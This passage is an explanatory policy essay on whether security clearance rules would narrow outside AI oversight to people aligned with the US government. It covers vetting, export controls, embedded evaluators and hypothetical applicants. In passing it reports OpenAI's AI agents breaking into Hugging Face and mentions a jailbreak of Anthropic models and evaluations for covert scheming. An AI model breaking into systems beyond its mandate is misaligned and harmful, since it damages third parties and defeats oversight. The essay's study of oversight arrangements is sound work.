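# Whether security clearance requirements limit AI oversight to people aligned with the state

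## What a security clearance is and who checks AI labs

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Governments created clearances for the officials, soldiers and contractors who handle state secrets, but clearances are now relevant to artificial intelligence too. During 2026, frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, began to let outside experts work on their premises and check their safety claims. Over the same period, governments moved parts of AI testing into classified settings and offered to help labs vet personnel. A rule requiring these outside experts to hold clearances would be an easy next step, and it raises the worry that only people aligned with the state would be left to check the labs.

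"Aligned with the state" can mean that a person tends to agree with the government, or that they depend on it for access or a career. These often go together, but a former official who earns her living from classified consulting work depends on the government even if she thinks its current AI policy is a mistake. Either kind of alignment could compromise an overseer, meaning anyone outside a lab's management who checks its systems or conduct.

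### How a US clearance works

In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, break the American process for vetting applicants into six steps.

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or in some cases a contractor that already holds a clearance, must first sponsor them for work that involves classified information. This filters candidates before any of the official criteria apply. A researcher without a sponsor never fills in the form and is never formally refused, so they have no decision to appeal.

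A sponsored applicant completes a long questionnaire, and a false or missing answer can itself lead to denial. The agency then runs quick checks on identity, citizenship, credit and criminal records. Some agencies issue an interim clearance at this point, which they can withdraw at any time. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records and may interview the applicant, their references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 per cent of these background investigations.

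The sponsoring agency makes the decision. One of its adjudicators weighs the file against the thirteen adjudicative guidelines in a directive known as SEAD 4. The guidelines apply across the government, but agencies have some discretion. Some add a polygraph or a psychological examination, and Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another would not. Appeal rights also vary by agency.

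After a favourable decision, a person can see specific classified information only if the agency grants the clearance and the government accepts that the person has a "need to know" that information. The levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) reflect how much damage a leak could do, and some Top Secret material is held in compartments that require separate permission. So an overseer with a Top Secret clearance could not see the results of a classified AI test unless someone agreed that her work required them.

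Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Holders used to face a new investigation every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check them against records of foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and credit, among other things. Holders must also report changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by others. The Defense Department found that continuous vetting revealed potentially adverse information three years sooner on average for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). The council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, was reporting on its own programme, but it is hardly surprising that continuous checks find problems sooner. An overseer with a clearance therefore has a lasting relationship with the government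 that granted it.

Getting a clearance can take longer than an AI evaluation lasts. The Performance Accountability Council put processing times in early 2021 at 141 days for a Top Secret clearance, down from 411, and 74 days for a Secret one, down from 173. Investigations had slowed again by the summer of 2024. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release, one of them said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model.

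Emergencies leave even less time to get a clearance. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers then investigated, spending six days on site in total. They published their findings in August. At the 2021 pace, a Secret clearance begun on the day of the break-in would have come through after they had finished. Interim clearances might ease the problem where an agency is willing to issue them. Otherwise a clearance rule would favour people who already hold a clearance, whatever the criteria for getting one.

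### Export limits, company checks and accreditation

Three other kinds of gatekeeping often get mixed up with clearances, and a rule-maker who confuses them may end up with the wrong instrument.

US export law restricts what technology foreign persons may see. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. If a lab in California shows controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats the disclosure as an export (a "deemed export"). Whether the lab needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality and immigration status. An evaluator who is a French citizen and a US permanent resident is not a foreign person under export law, so a lab could show her the technology without a licence. But she would ordinarily be ineligible for a security clearance, because the US grants clearances only to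 citizens, with narrow exceptions.

A lab can also run its own checks on anyone to whom it gives access. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* requires the company's suppliers to follow "industry standard practices for vetting" their staff, but it is unclear whether this covers safety assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI in many cases approves each team member among the outside assessors it admitted in November 2026. Passing a lab's check gives no access to state secrets, and the process lets the company choose who examines it. Government vetting has an advantage here, because federal adjudicators don't work for the lab.

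Accreditation means that a professional body or regulator has certified that a person or firm is competent and follows set professional standards, as with financial auditors. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with labs or what their reports must include. Several evaluation groups have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions that also covers conflicts of interest, but adopting it falls far short of earning a licence. A security clearance can't fill this gap because it doesn't show that the holder could find a hidden fault in a training run.

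Even the federal government vets many people without giving them a clearance. Walsh and colleagues describe "public trust" positions, in which poor judgement or misconduct could harm government operations or public confidence. People in these positions are vetted but don't need access to classified information. A government that wanted some assurance about overseers could use the same approach if it had no secrets to show them.

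### Who checks frontier labs in December 2026

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In those evaluations, outsiders mostly received a model to test. A newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works temporarily inside a lab with access to internal models, records and staff.

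In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, dates the same promise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to 12 September. Anthropic then announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply its evaluators, which NPR called the field's first embedded partnership. At the end of the month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

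OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November, on terms that several AI safety researchers consider much narrower than what Altman promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

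The main overseers now at work are these:

| Overseer | Kind of body | Work at the labs |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Looks for behaviour that OpenAI did not intend in its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward); a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models covertly work against their developers |
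| Transluce | Nonprofit | Six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Commercial firm | Analyses the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | Embedded at Anthropic with employee-like access |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department centre | Tests AI models for the US government |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government body | Tests models, including for signs that they would resist human control |

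Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. The table is also incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also lists SecureBio, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs, which tests for network attacks. The field is still small, though. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, estimated for NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A clearance requirement that excluded even a handful of them, or a few of their best people, would have a noticeable effect.

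The two government bodies work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, described in the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. (CAISSI was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the AI Safety Institute before June 2025.) Unlike private evaluators, CAISSI's employees are federal staff, so they already go through government vetting, and any whose job involves classified information need a clearance. That requirement comes with the job and is little guide to what a private evaluator should have to show.

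State law may require labs to accept additional auditors. In its report on the Accord, NPR said that no law mandated third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Illinois's SB 315 may be an exception, which readers can check in the bill's text. An auditor acting under a statute would have a more secure position than the private evaluators in the table, who work at a lab because the lab agreed to have them.

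None of these arrangements has a publicly known requirement for a security clearance. Press accounts of OpenAI's four agreements describe in some detail who may see what, but none mentions a clearance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, but none for clearances. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the phrase "scoped rules of access" for limits set by companies. The contracts could still require clearances, since they can contain conditions that neither side publishes. On the public record, though, the debate is largely about a possible future rule, and evidence of what it would do has to come mostly from other fields where governments have long required clearances.

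### Three claims to test separately

The worry about state-aligned oversight bundles together three claims. Each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that clearances screen activists, critics, academics and foreign experts out of the pool of overseers. Testing it means looking at the criteria, how adjudicators apply them, and the people who never found a sponsor or never sought a clearance, since refusal rates don't include that last group. If the claim holds, the remaining overseers might agree with the government more than the original pool did. That doesn't necessarily follow, because someone refused over foreign relatives or unpaid debts may have had no quarrel with the state.

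Another concern is that overseers depend on the government to keep their clearances, which gives it control over them. Even if clearances were granted fairly, an agency could still withdraw one or decide that a troublesome overseer no longer had a need to know. The relevant evidence is whether governments have used these powers against critics, and whether cleared people still challenge governments anyway.

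The last claim is that clearances test for the wrong kind of trustworthiness. The process assesses whether a person can be trusted to protect secrets. An AI auditor can pass that test and still fail at the job because they lack the technical skill, have money at stake in the lab, or soften an unwelcome finding to keep access. Testing this claim would mean comparing what the adjudicative guidelines measure with how audits go wrong.

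The distinction matters when drafting a rule because each problem needs a different remedy. Wider sponsorship would reduce exclusion but would not address revocation. An independent appeal body might limit a government's hold over cleared overseers, but it would not make them better auditors. If the main problem is that clearances measure the wrong thing, even a quick and fair clearance system would need a separate check on competence and conflicts of interest.

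## When an outside overseer needs a clearance

Anyone writing a vetting rule for overseers should start by listing what each person will see, because people with the same job title can do different work. If one embedded evaluator at a lab reads incident reports while another at the same lab compares a model's hacking skills with a secret government benchmark, only the second needs a clearance.

Most of what an overseer might see falls into four groups:

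- classified information, including secret government test sets and nuclear-weapon data
- export-controlled technology
- trade secrets, such as source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training)
- ordinary safety records, such as incident reports, test results and internal policies

The law requires a clearance only for classified information, and the type of clearance matters. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear information, Q and L, which are roughly equivalent to Top Secret and Secret according to Dunlap Bennett & Ludwig's *Ultimate Guide to Security Clearance* (2025). An overseer could therefore meet a rule that requires "a clearance" and still hold the wrong type.

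Access to export-controlled technology depends on a person's nationality and immigration status. The lab decides whom to trust with its trade secrets and normally asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary safety records usually require no more than that agreement. Source code can be both a trade secret and export-controlled, and the overseer then has to satisfy both rules. A lab or an agency can also choose to require a clearance by contract for unclassified material, but that choice needs its own justification.

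### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

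The order doesn't define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads this as letting one official both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The White House intends to keep the framework secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

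Still, the classified part is fairly narrow. The order covers cyber capabilities, and nothing in it classifies the models themselves, the labs' own tests or research into whether models deceive their developers. An uncleared expert can still run her own hacking tests on a model if the lab lets her. But she can't see the government's test tasks, check its scoring or argue that its threshold is too high. If her results differ from the NSA's, she may never find out why. The agencies can share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

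There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A realistic test of hacking ability might include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal what the NSA knows how to do. Developers could also train their models on a published test. These reasons apply more to the test tasks than to the threshold, which the NSA could probably describe in general terms without revealing the tasks.

Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they rely on the government for money rather than on the developers they would assess. They might catch the NSA's technical errors, but their funding would make them less reassuring to someone worried about overseers who depend on the state.

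More testing methods may also come to require a clearance. On 5 June, Trump issued a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels". These methods are for the government's own use of AI, so they place no new restriction on an evaluator at a private lab. She could still be at a disadvantage if she can't read the best reliability tests.

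### Export controls and the June 2026 letter

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. AI makes the deemed-export rule unusually hard to comply with, because the controlled information may not exist until someone prompts a model to produce it. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled technology. They give the example of testing a model for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks, which could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. A foreign evaluator could therefore receive an export during the test, even without prior access to controlled technology.

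Semiconductor firms, aerospace companies and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades, using technology control plans, which are written procedures for who can see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel propose adapting these plans for AI labs. Other industries log who opened which file, while labs would log what people ask a model and what it answers. Khawam and Schnabel write about employees, but a lab could easily include visiting overseers in the same plan.

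Sometimes the lab will need a licence as well. Each application covers one foreign person and includes their CV, and the lab must keep them off the controlled work while it waits for an answer. Labs can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence under existing exceptions, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate set of rules for military technology, include a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to keep some people away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but that this is no reason to keep them away from models altogether.

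In a much broader move on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The dispute started when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that it had found a way around the models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction. Amodei later realised that the models would have to go offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

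Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies one of these as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

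Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and that the process was neither transparent nor fair. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Axios reported that cybersecurity experts made a similar technical point in an open letter. A US official, however, told Axios that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, and the NSA had found Anthropic's initial fixes inadequate. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

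Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. In a letter of 26 June, he let Anthropic's foreign employees, a list of approved organisations and those organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The models came back the next day.

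None of this changed anyone's security clearance, but if Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans, every foreign evaluator would have lost access immediately. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and its British staff would have needed a licence to continue. There is no sign that the government was targeting overseers. Its stated concern was foreign military intelligence, with China and Russia among the countries named in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. But even if a rule-maker drops a clearance requirement to keep foreign experts, export controls can still exclude them.

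Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", whereas Mayer Brown used "foreign person", an export-law term that does not cover permanent residents. A vetting rule that uses the two terms interchangeably could exclude permanent residents by accident.

### Vetting scaled to access

The law gives labs much more freedom with trade secrets, so they need a way to decide who can see the most sensitive ones. Khawam and Schnabel argue that the depth of vetting should depend on how much harm a person could do with their access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also face a closer look at their foreign contacts. The most rigorous checks would be for the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards.

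The federal government already grades its national security positions by the damage their holders could do, under the rule in eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. Khawam and Schnabel also borrow ITAR's idea of screening for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties, so an evaluator's citizenship alone wouldn't decide the outcome.

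I find this hard to fault as an alternative to a nationality ban, but it has a weakness at the top tier.

For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the SEAD 4 guidelines, including those on foreign influence and foreign preference. A lab that did this could exclude the same people as a clearance requirement would, without necessarily offering them an appeal.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a more detailed proposal for protecting AI models from the most capable state hackers. It focuses on measures that labs would need to start planning now to have in place by 2028 or 2029. It would use an industry scheme instead of government clearances. The lab would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Everyone would complete a private version of the government's clearance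 questionnaire, and people at the top two levels would also go through interviews.

The obligations grow with the level. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, which could be awkward for an evaluator whose main employer is a university or a nonprofit. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. The proposal leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

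According to the published standard, labs may eventually need government involvement because private vetting offers limited protection against a hostile state. A draft web version of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* is more definite and describes two routes to the most sensitive access. On the first, the government investigates and approves people under a formal partnership with the lab. The draft rates this route as the strongest assurance, but it may require new legal authority. The second is the SenL scheme, which a lab could run by itself.

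An outside overseer might not need a clearance or SenL-5 approval. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows people without SenL-5 approval to enter the most secure areas if an approved person escorts them throughout and the lab logs what they do. This is useful for short visits, but the escort will probably work for the lab, so the lab would be able to watch its inspectors as they work.

Labs may also get government help with vetting under NSPM-11. The memorandum directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, among other things. Officials had until 3 October 2026 to develop the partnerships, and it is unclear whether any lab has received vetting help. The clause creates no clearance requirement and doesn't mention outside overseers.

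Khawam and Schnabel want the government to follow through, partly because of California law. An employer there who commissions certain background reports must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. If the government helped, it could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would be convenient for the lab, but an overseer could lose her place because of a recommendation whose basis neither she nor the lab could examine.

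### Sorting the tasks of a six-person team

Suppose a nonprofit sends six people to a US lab for four months. The team and its tasks are invented, but the team size and duration match Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI. Four members are US citizens, one with a Top Secret clearance and another with an Energy Department Q clearance, both obtained through other government work. The fifth is a French citizen with US permanent residence, and the sixth is a British citizen on a work visa.

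| Task | What governs it | Clearance needed by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Read safety policies and incident reports | Confidentiality agreement | No |
| Interview staff about safety concerns | Confidentiality agreement | No |
| Review logs of how the lab monitors its AI agents | Confidentiality agreement and the lab's basic checks | No |
| Question an unreleased model for signs of deception | The lab's vetting, plus an export check for the British member | No |
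| Analyse a model's internals using its weights | The lab's strictest vetting or an escort, plus an export check | No |
| Run the lab's own hacking and bioweapon tests | Export controls; the British member may need a licence | No |
| Compare the lab's hacking results with the government's classified benchmark | Classification rules | Yes, and a need to know |
| Test the model with classified questions about nuclear weapons | Classification rules for nuclear information | Yes, from the Energy Department, and a need to know |

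Two of the eight tasks need a clearance. The proportion would be higher for a team that specialised in cyberattacks or weapons, and a team that only looked for deceptive behaviour might need none.

Requiring all six people to hold clearances for the sake of those two tasks would do a lot of damage. It would ordinarily exclude the French and British members because they aren't US citizens. A Department of Defense directive allows some immigrants a "limited access authorization", but this isn't a full clearance. The two uncleared Americans would have to wait. At the pace of early 2021, a Secret clearance would arrive with about seven weeks of the assignment left, and a Top Secret clearance would arrive after it had ended. The government has the same difficulty when it needs outside AI experts in a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring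 and clearance mechanisms don't adequately support bringing them in at short notice.

If the rule applied to tasks instead, all six people could take part. The two with clearances would handle the classified work, if the agencies agreed they had a need to know. The lab would check whether the British member needed a licence for the hacking and bioweapon tests, and could give those tests to someone else in the meantime. A Chinese citizen on the same visa could probably never work on the weapons-related tests, but could still read incident reports and interview staff.

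With the team split this way, the cleared members couldn't tell their colleagues what they had seen, so the final report might contain a conclusion that four of the six team members couldn't check. An unclassified summary from the agency would help. If the agency doesn't provide one, the team could leave both classified tasks to government testers and state in its report that it hadn't examined them. The lab and the team should also review the list whenever the work changes, because someone who begins with the lab's own hacking tests may later have good reason to ask for the government's results.

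## How the clearance criteria apply to activists, critics, academics and foreign experts

Overseers who need a clearance must satisfy SEAD 4, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has published as *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). As written, the guidelines are more lenient toward critics than many people would expect, and much harsher toward anyone who has leaked a company's documents.

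The guidelines took effect on 8 June 2017, and agencies were still using them in 2026. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputed clearance cases involving defence contractors' staff, applied them in a drug case that began that February. A federal rule moved medical marijuana into a less restrictive legal category in 2026, but according to Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), people with clearances still can't use it unless the guidelines change too. The Energy Department adopted the same national standards for nuclear information in January 2018 in its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, so Q and L clearances use the same criteria.

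The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. These decisions are probably the best public evidence of how judges interpret the guidelines, but they're a skewed sample because easy approvals never reach a hearing.

### The guidelines that matter most for overseers

Eight of the thirteen guidelines bear directly on the people most likely to oversee AI labs. The other five cover sexual behaviour, money, alcohol, mental health and the use of computer systems. Those can sink an application too, but usually for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics or profession. (A security researcher who once broke into a network without permission would be an exception.)

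| Guideline | What can raise a concern | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | Advocating sabotage, terrorism or sedition; sympathy with people who use violence or other illegal means to influence the government | Leaving a group on learning of its unlawful aims; brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest; the passage of time |
| B: Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or professional associates abroad, if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure; large foreign investments | Casual and infrequent contact; deep ties to the United States; a relationship unlikely to force a choice between countries |
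| C: Foreign preference | Acquiring another citizenship; seeking a job with a foreign government; hiding a foreign passport | Citizenship by birth or parentage; a low-risk country; official approval |
| E: Personal conduct | Lying during vetting; releasing a company's proprietary information; breaking a written commitment to an employer | Prompt correction of a false answer; a minor or old offence; an unreliable accusation |
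| H: Drugs | Illegal use; a positive test; a stated intention to continue | Infrequent use long ago; evidence of abstinence; completed treatment |
| J: Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge; a pattern of minor offences; current probation | The passage of time; no reliable evidence; signs of rehabilitation |
| K: Handling protected information | Disclosing classified, sensitive or proprietary information, including to the media | The passage of time; an accidental breach, promptly reported; poor training |
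| L: Outside activities | Paid or voluntary work for a foreign body, or for an organisation that publishes on defence or protected technology | A security office finds no conflict; the person stops the activity |

Guideline L could affect almost every private evaluator. It covers work for "any foreign, domestic, or international organization" that analyses, discusses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A US nonprofit that publishes reports on AI models' hacking skills could well fit that description. An evaluator's ordinary job might then count as a potential security concern, even if she has never left the country.

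Outside work matters under Guideline L only if it conflicts with someone's security responsibilities and could make a leak more likely, and a security office can decide that it does neither. The only other mitigating condition is giving up the work. For an evaluator, that could mean leaving the organisation that made her an independent overseer. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a plain-language guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, mentions only foreign employers in its examples for Guideline L, so someone who relied on it could miss this problem.

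Work for an allied government can also raise a concern. A US citizen who had spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute would have to explain that job under Guideline C. She would have a good answer, since an adjudicator can treat Britain as a low-risk country.

Of the SEAD 4 criteria, the one on drug use comes closest to a flat ban. A law known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and agencies can't waive it. This could matter for AI researchers in California, where recreational marijuana is legal under state law but not under federal law. But in a 2026 case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals treated past recreational use as relevant but "not determinative". An applicant can strengthen her case by signing a statement that she will abstain and that any future use is grounds for revocation. Some applicants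 still fail, as one did before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026) in March.

### How adjudicators weigh the evidence

Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator judges the "whole person" on all the reliable information investigators have found, good or bad, rather than adding up the concerns and refusing anyone above a certain score. Nine factors guide how much past conduct should count. They include how serious and recent it was, how old the person was, why she did it, whether someone could use it to blackmail her, and whether she is likely to do it again. A shoplifting conviction at 18 could matter very little for a 45-year-old professor.

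The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt "in favor of the national security", and so against the applicant. An applicant can therefore be refused because investigators couldn't establish that a risk was small, whereas uncertainty in a criminal trial helps the defendant. This puts people with lives abroad at a disadvantage even if they've done nothing wrong, because American investigators find it harder to check relatives and other contacts in a city like Chengdu than in the United States.

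Current drug users are banned from holding a clearance. For other applicants, a single concern can be enough for a refusal under SEAD 4, and an agency can stop investigating once it has reliable and serious adverse information. Walsh and colleagues are therefore a bit too reassuring when they tell applicants that no single issue is automatically disqualifying.

Agencies can also grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring or restricted access, or with a warning that another incident could lead to revocation. They can waive a substantial concern if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs it. An agency that badly wanted a particular AI expert would therefore have several ways to clear that person, but it has no duty to use them. The Supreme Court wrote in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which clearance judges still quote, that "no one has a 'right' to a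 security clearance."

### What the rules protect

Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that governs access to classified information, commits the government not to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation. SEAD 4 repeats the commitment and adds that adjudicators can't hold mental health counselling, by itself, against anyone. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* also require agencies to make sure vetting staff don't discriminate unlawfully, including when they vet people from the private sector.

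Political opinion isn't on the list, so lawful speech and association are protected mostly by the Constitution and by the way Guideline A describes disloyalty. Its examples concern advocating serious crimes such as sabotage and terrorism, and associating or sympathising with people who commit them or who use illegal means to influence the government. The guideline states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so an applicant doesn't have to show that she supports the president's AI policy. None of the examples would cover marching against data centres, belonging to a group that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, or telling Congress that the NSA's testing plan is bad.

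I think this protection is real but weaker than it should be for AI overseers. SEAD 4 requires applicants to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", and it includes no guidance to adjudicators that criticism of the government is compatible with loyalty, though adding a sentence to that effect would have no downside.

The protection for national origin is also incomplete. Although an adjudicator can't reject a scientist because she was born in China, they can reject her because her parents still live there. Most people born in China have relatives there, so a rule that is neutral about birthplace still affects them more than others.

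### Why most foreign experts are ineligible

*Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) states plainly that a clearance requires citizenship, a rule that comes from Executive Order 12968. The rule is separate from the thirteen guidelines, so the whole-person judgement can't make a non-citizen eligible, however long she has lived in the country.

Requiring citizenship makes some sense, because a clearance depends on loyalty to the United States and a past that American investigators can check, and citizenship is a rough proxy for both. But the requirement can fail badly in individual cases, because an adjudicator never gets to consider whether a particular foreigner is trustworthy.

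The executive order makes a narrow exception for foreigners with special expertise. If an agency has compelling reasons, it can give such a person limited access to classified information for a specific project. She can't see anything more sensitive than the US could release to her own country, and investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of her life. The Defense Department calls this a Limited Access Authorization. For contractors' staff it goes no higher than the Secret level, and it generally excludes intelligence information and nuclear-weapon data.

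A British evaluator might therefore see part of a classified cyber benchmark if the US was willing to share that part with Britain. She could still miss the most useful part, because intelligence information is excluded and the NSA has a role in the testing. A Chinese evaluator would have almost no chance, because the US would release very little classified information to China. Neither could count on getting the authorisation, because the agency decides whether to offer it.

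### An activist arrested outside a lab

Four hypothetical applicants are all US citizens with a sponsor and a job that requires classified access. They already meet requirements that exclude many people, so their cases depend only on the guidelines.

The activist is 27 and belongs to a group that wants governments to halt the training of larger AI models. Two years ago, police arrested her during a sit-in at the entrance to a lab. Prosecutors dropped the trespassing charge.

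The activist's membership and views shouldn't count against her, but her arrest at the sit-in can, because Guideline J applies to credible evidence of a crime even if no one was prosecuted. According to Walsh and colleagues, the vetting questionnaire requires applicants to report some arrests even if a court later dismissed the charges or expunged the record. If she leaves out an arrest she had to report, the omission could hurt her application more than the sit-in.

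Time normally mitigates a single non-violent arrest. But mitigation also depends partly on whether the applicant would do it again, and an activist arrested at a sit-in may think that the sit-in was right. Someone who drove drunk at 22 can say that he regrets it and has changed, while a committed activist might have to choose between answering honestly and helping her application. If she has three arrests and plans to risk another, the doubt rule will probably lead to a denial.

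Guideline A is mostly about treason, terrorism and political violence, but it could also be used against activists who break the law peacefully. It covers association or sympathy with people who use "any other illegal or unconstitutional means" to influence the government or to prevent others from exercising their rights. That wording would let an adjudicator include a group that blocks the doors of federal buildings, and perhaps one that blocks a lab's employees from going to work, though this would be a harsh reading for a peaceful trespass.

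Honesty alone wouldn't be enough. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00732* (July 2026), the judge found that the applicant had refuted the concerns about personal conduct, but still denied the clearance because of criminal conduct. The case only illustrates in general how the two guidelines work separately, and one arrest at a sit-in could easily lead to a different result. I expect an activist with one old arrest would have a decent chance of getting a clearance, and one who still regularly risks arrest would have a poor one.

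### A public critic with no other concern

The critic is a policy researcher who writes newspaper columns attacking the government's approach to AI. She has testified to Congress that the classified benchmark is a mistake. She has no foreign ties, debts, arrests or drug use.

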